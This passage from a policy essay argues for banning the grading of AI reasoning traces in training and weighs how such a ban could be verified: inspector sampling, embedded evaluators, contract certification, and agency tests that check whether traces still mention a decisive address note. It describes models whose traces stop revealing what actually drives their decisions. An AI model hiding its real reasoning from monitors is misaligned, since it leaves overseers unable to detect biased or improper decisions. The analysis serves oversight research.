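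Agencies also select models. If a housing agency switched vendors because of one embarrassing trace, it would reward the company whose model wrote blander traces, and a ban that applied only to developers wouldn't prevent that.

A complete ban on using traces would go too far, because developers read them to discover cheating. If a developer reads a trace and learns that its agent judged appeals by address, it should be free to fix the problem. It could train the model on pairs of appeals that differ only in the address and reward consistent decisions. The ban should apply to scoring the text of the traces, including using cleaner traces as proof that the fix worked.

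### How could an outsider verify the ban?

An outsider can't detect a violation from a model's traces alone. If a new model mentions Alder Court less often, the developer might have penalized such remarks, but the model might also have stopped taking addresses into account or started writing shorter traces. OpenAI itself has not found the cause of the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability.

Inspectors inside the company could check whether the programs and models that assigned rewards had access to the traces. They would have to be thorough, because traces can be graded by accident. To have a 95 percent chance of catching an error that exposed one trace in 10,000, they would need to check a random sample of about 30,000 training examples. Software can easily scan that many, but the inspectors would have to trust the scanner or build their own.

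OpenAI's embedded assessors have some of the necessary access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months studying, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine oversight and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), give Apollo Research relevant training data, saved versions of models and records of training interventions. METR can sample attempts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Both could find evidence of grading in the material they examine, but a ban would cover every training run, including those for small, cheap models that an agency might buy.

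The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a broader proposal from METR for investigating serious incidents. Independent researchers would be allowed to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data with automated classifiers. For the most thorough investigations, developers would also retrain models without certain data to see whether the behavior changed. Retraining could help show whether a particular part of training had made traces less candid, but it would be expensive as a routine check.

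Selection would be harder to prove than grading, because the decision to release one version over another may be made in a meeting or a chat. Von Arx told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. So if an employee told an assessor about a violation, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

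Contracts could make up for some of this. If a federal vendor had to certify that it had not trained or selected its models on the content of traces, a knowingly false certificate could lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act. The Act also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. It covers reckless disregard of the truth but not innocent mistakes, so a company would have a reason to check its training code but might escape liability for an accident like Anthropic's. A contract would have no effect on an open-weight model that the agency had downloaded itself.

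If the agency trained its own copy of such a model, the evidence would be easier to find. The National Archives' August memo lists copies of agency records used to train AI as likely federal records, and no general schedule yet allows agencies to destroy them.

An agency can also monitor the result without access to the developer. Before adopting a new model, it could run the same few hundred test appeals through the old and new models, with and without the note about Alder Court. Suppose the note accounted for at least a quarter of the old model's denials, and its traces mentioned the building in 60 of every 100 cases where it mattered. If both figures were lower for the new model, the model might have improved. If the note still accounted for a quarter of the denials but the traces mentioned the building in only 10 of every 100 such cases, the agency would know that the traces had become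 less useful. It couldn't prove that anyone had broken the ban, but it could reject the model or stop relying on its traces.
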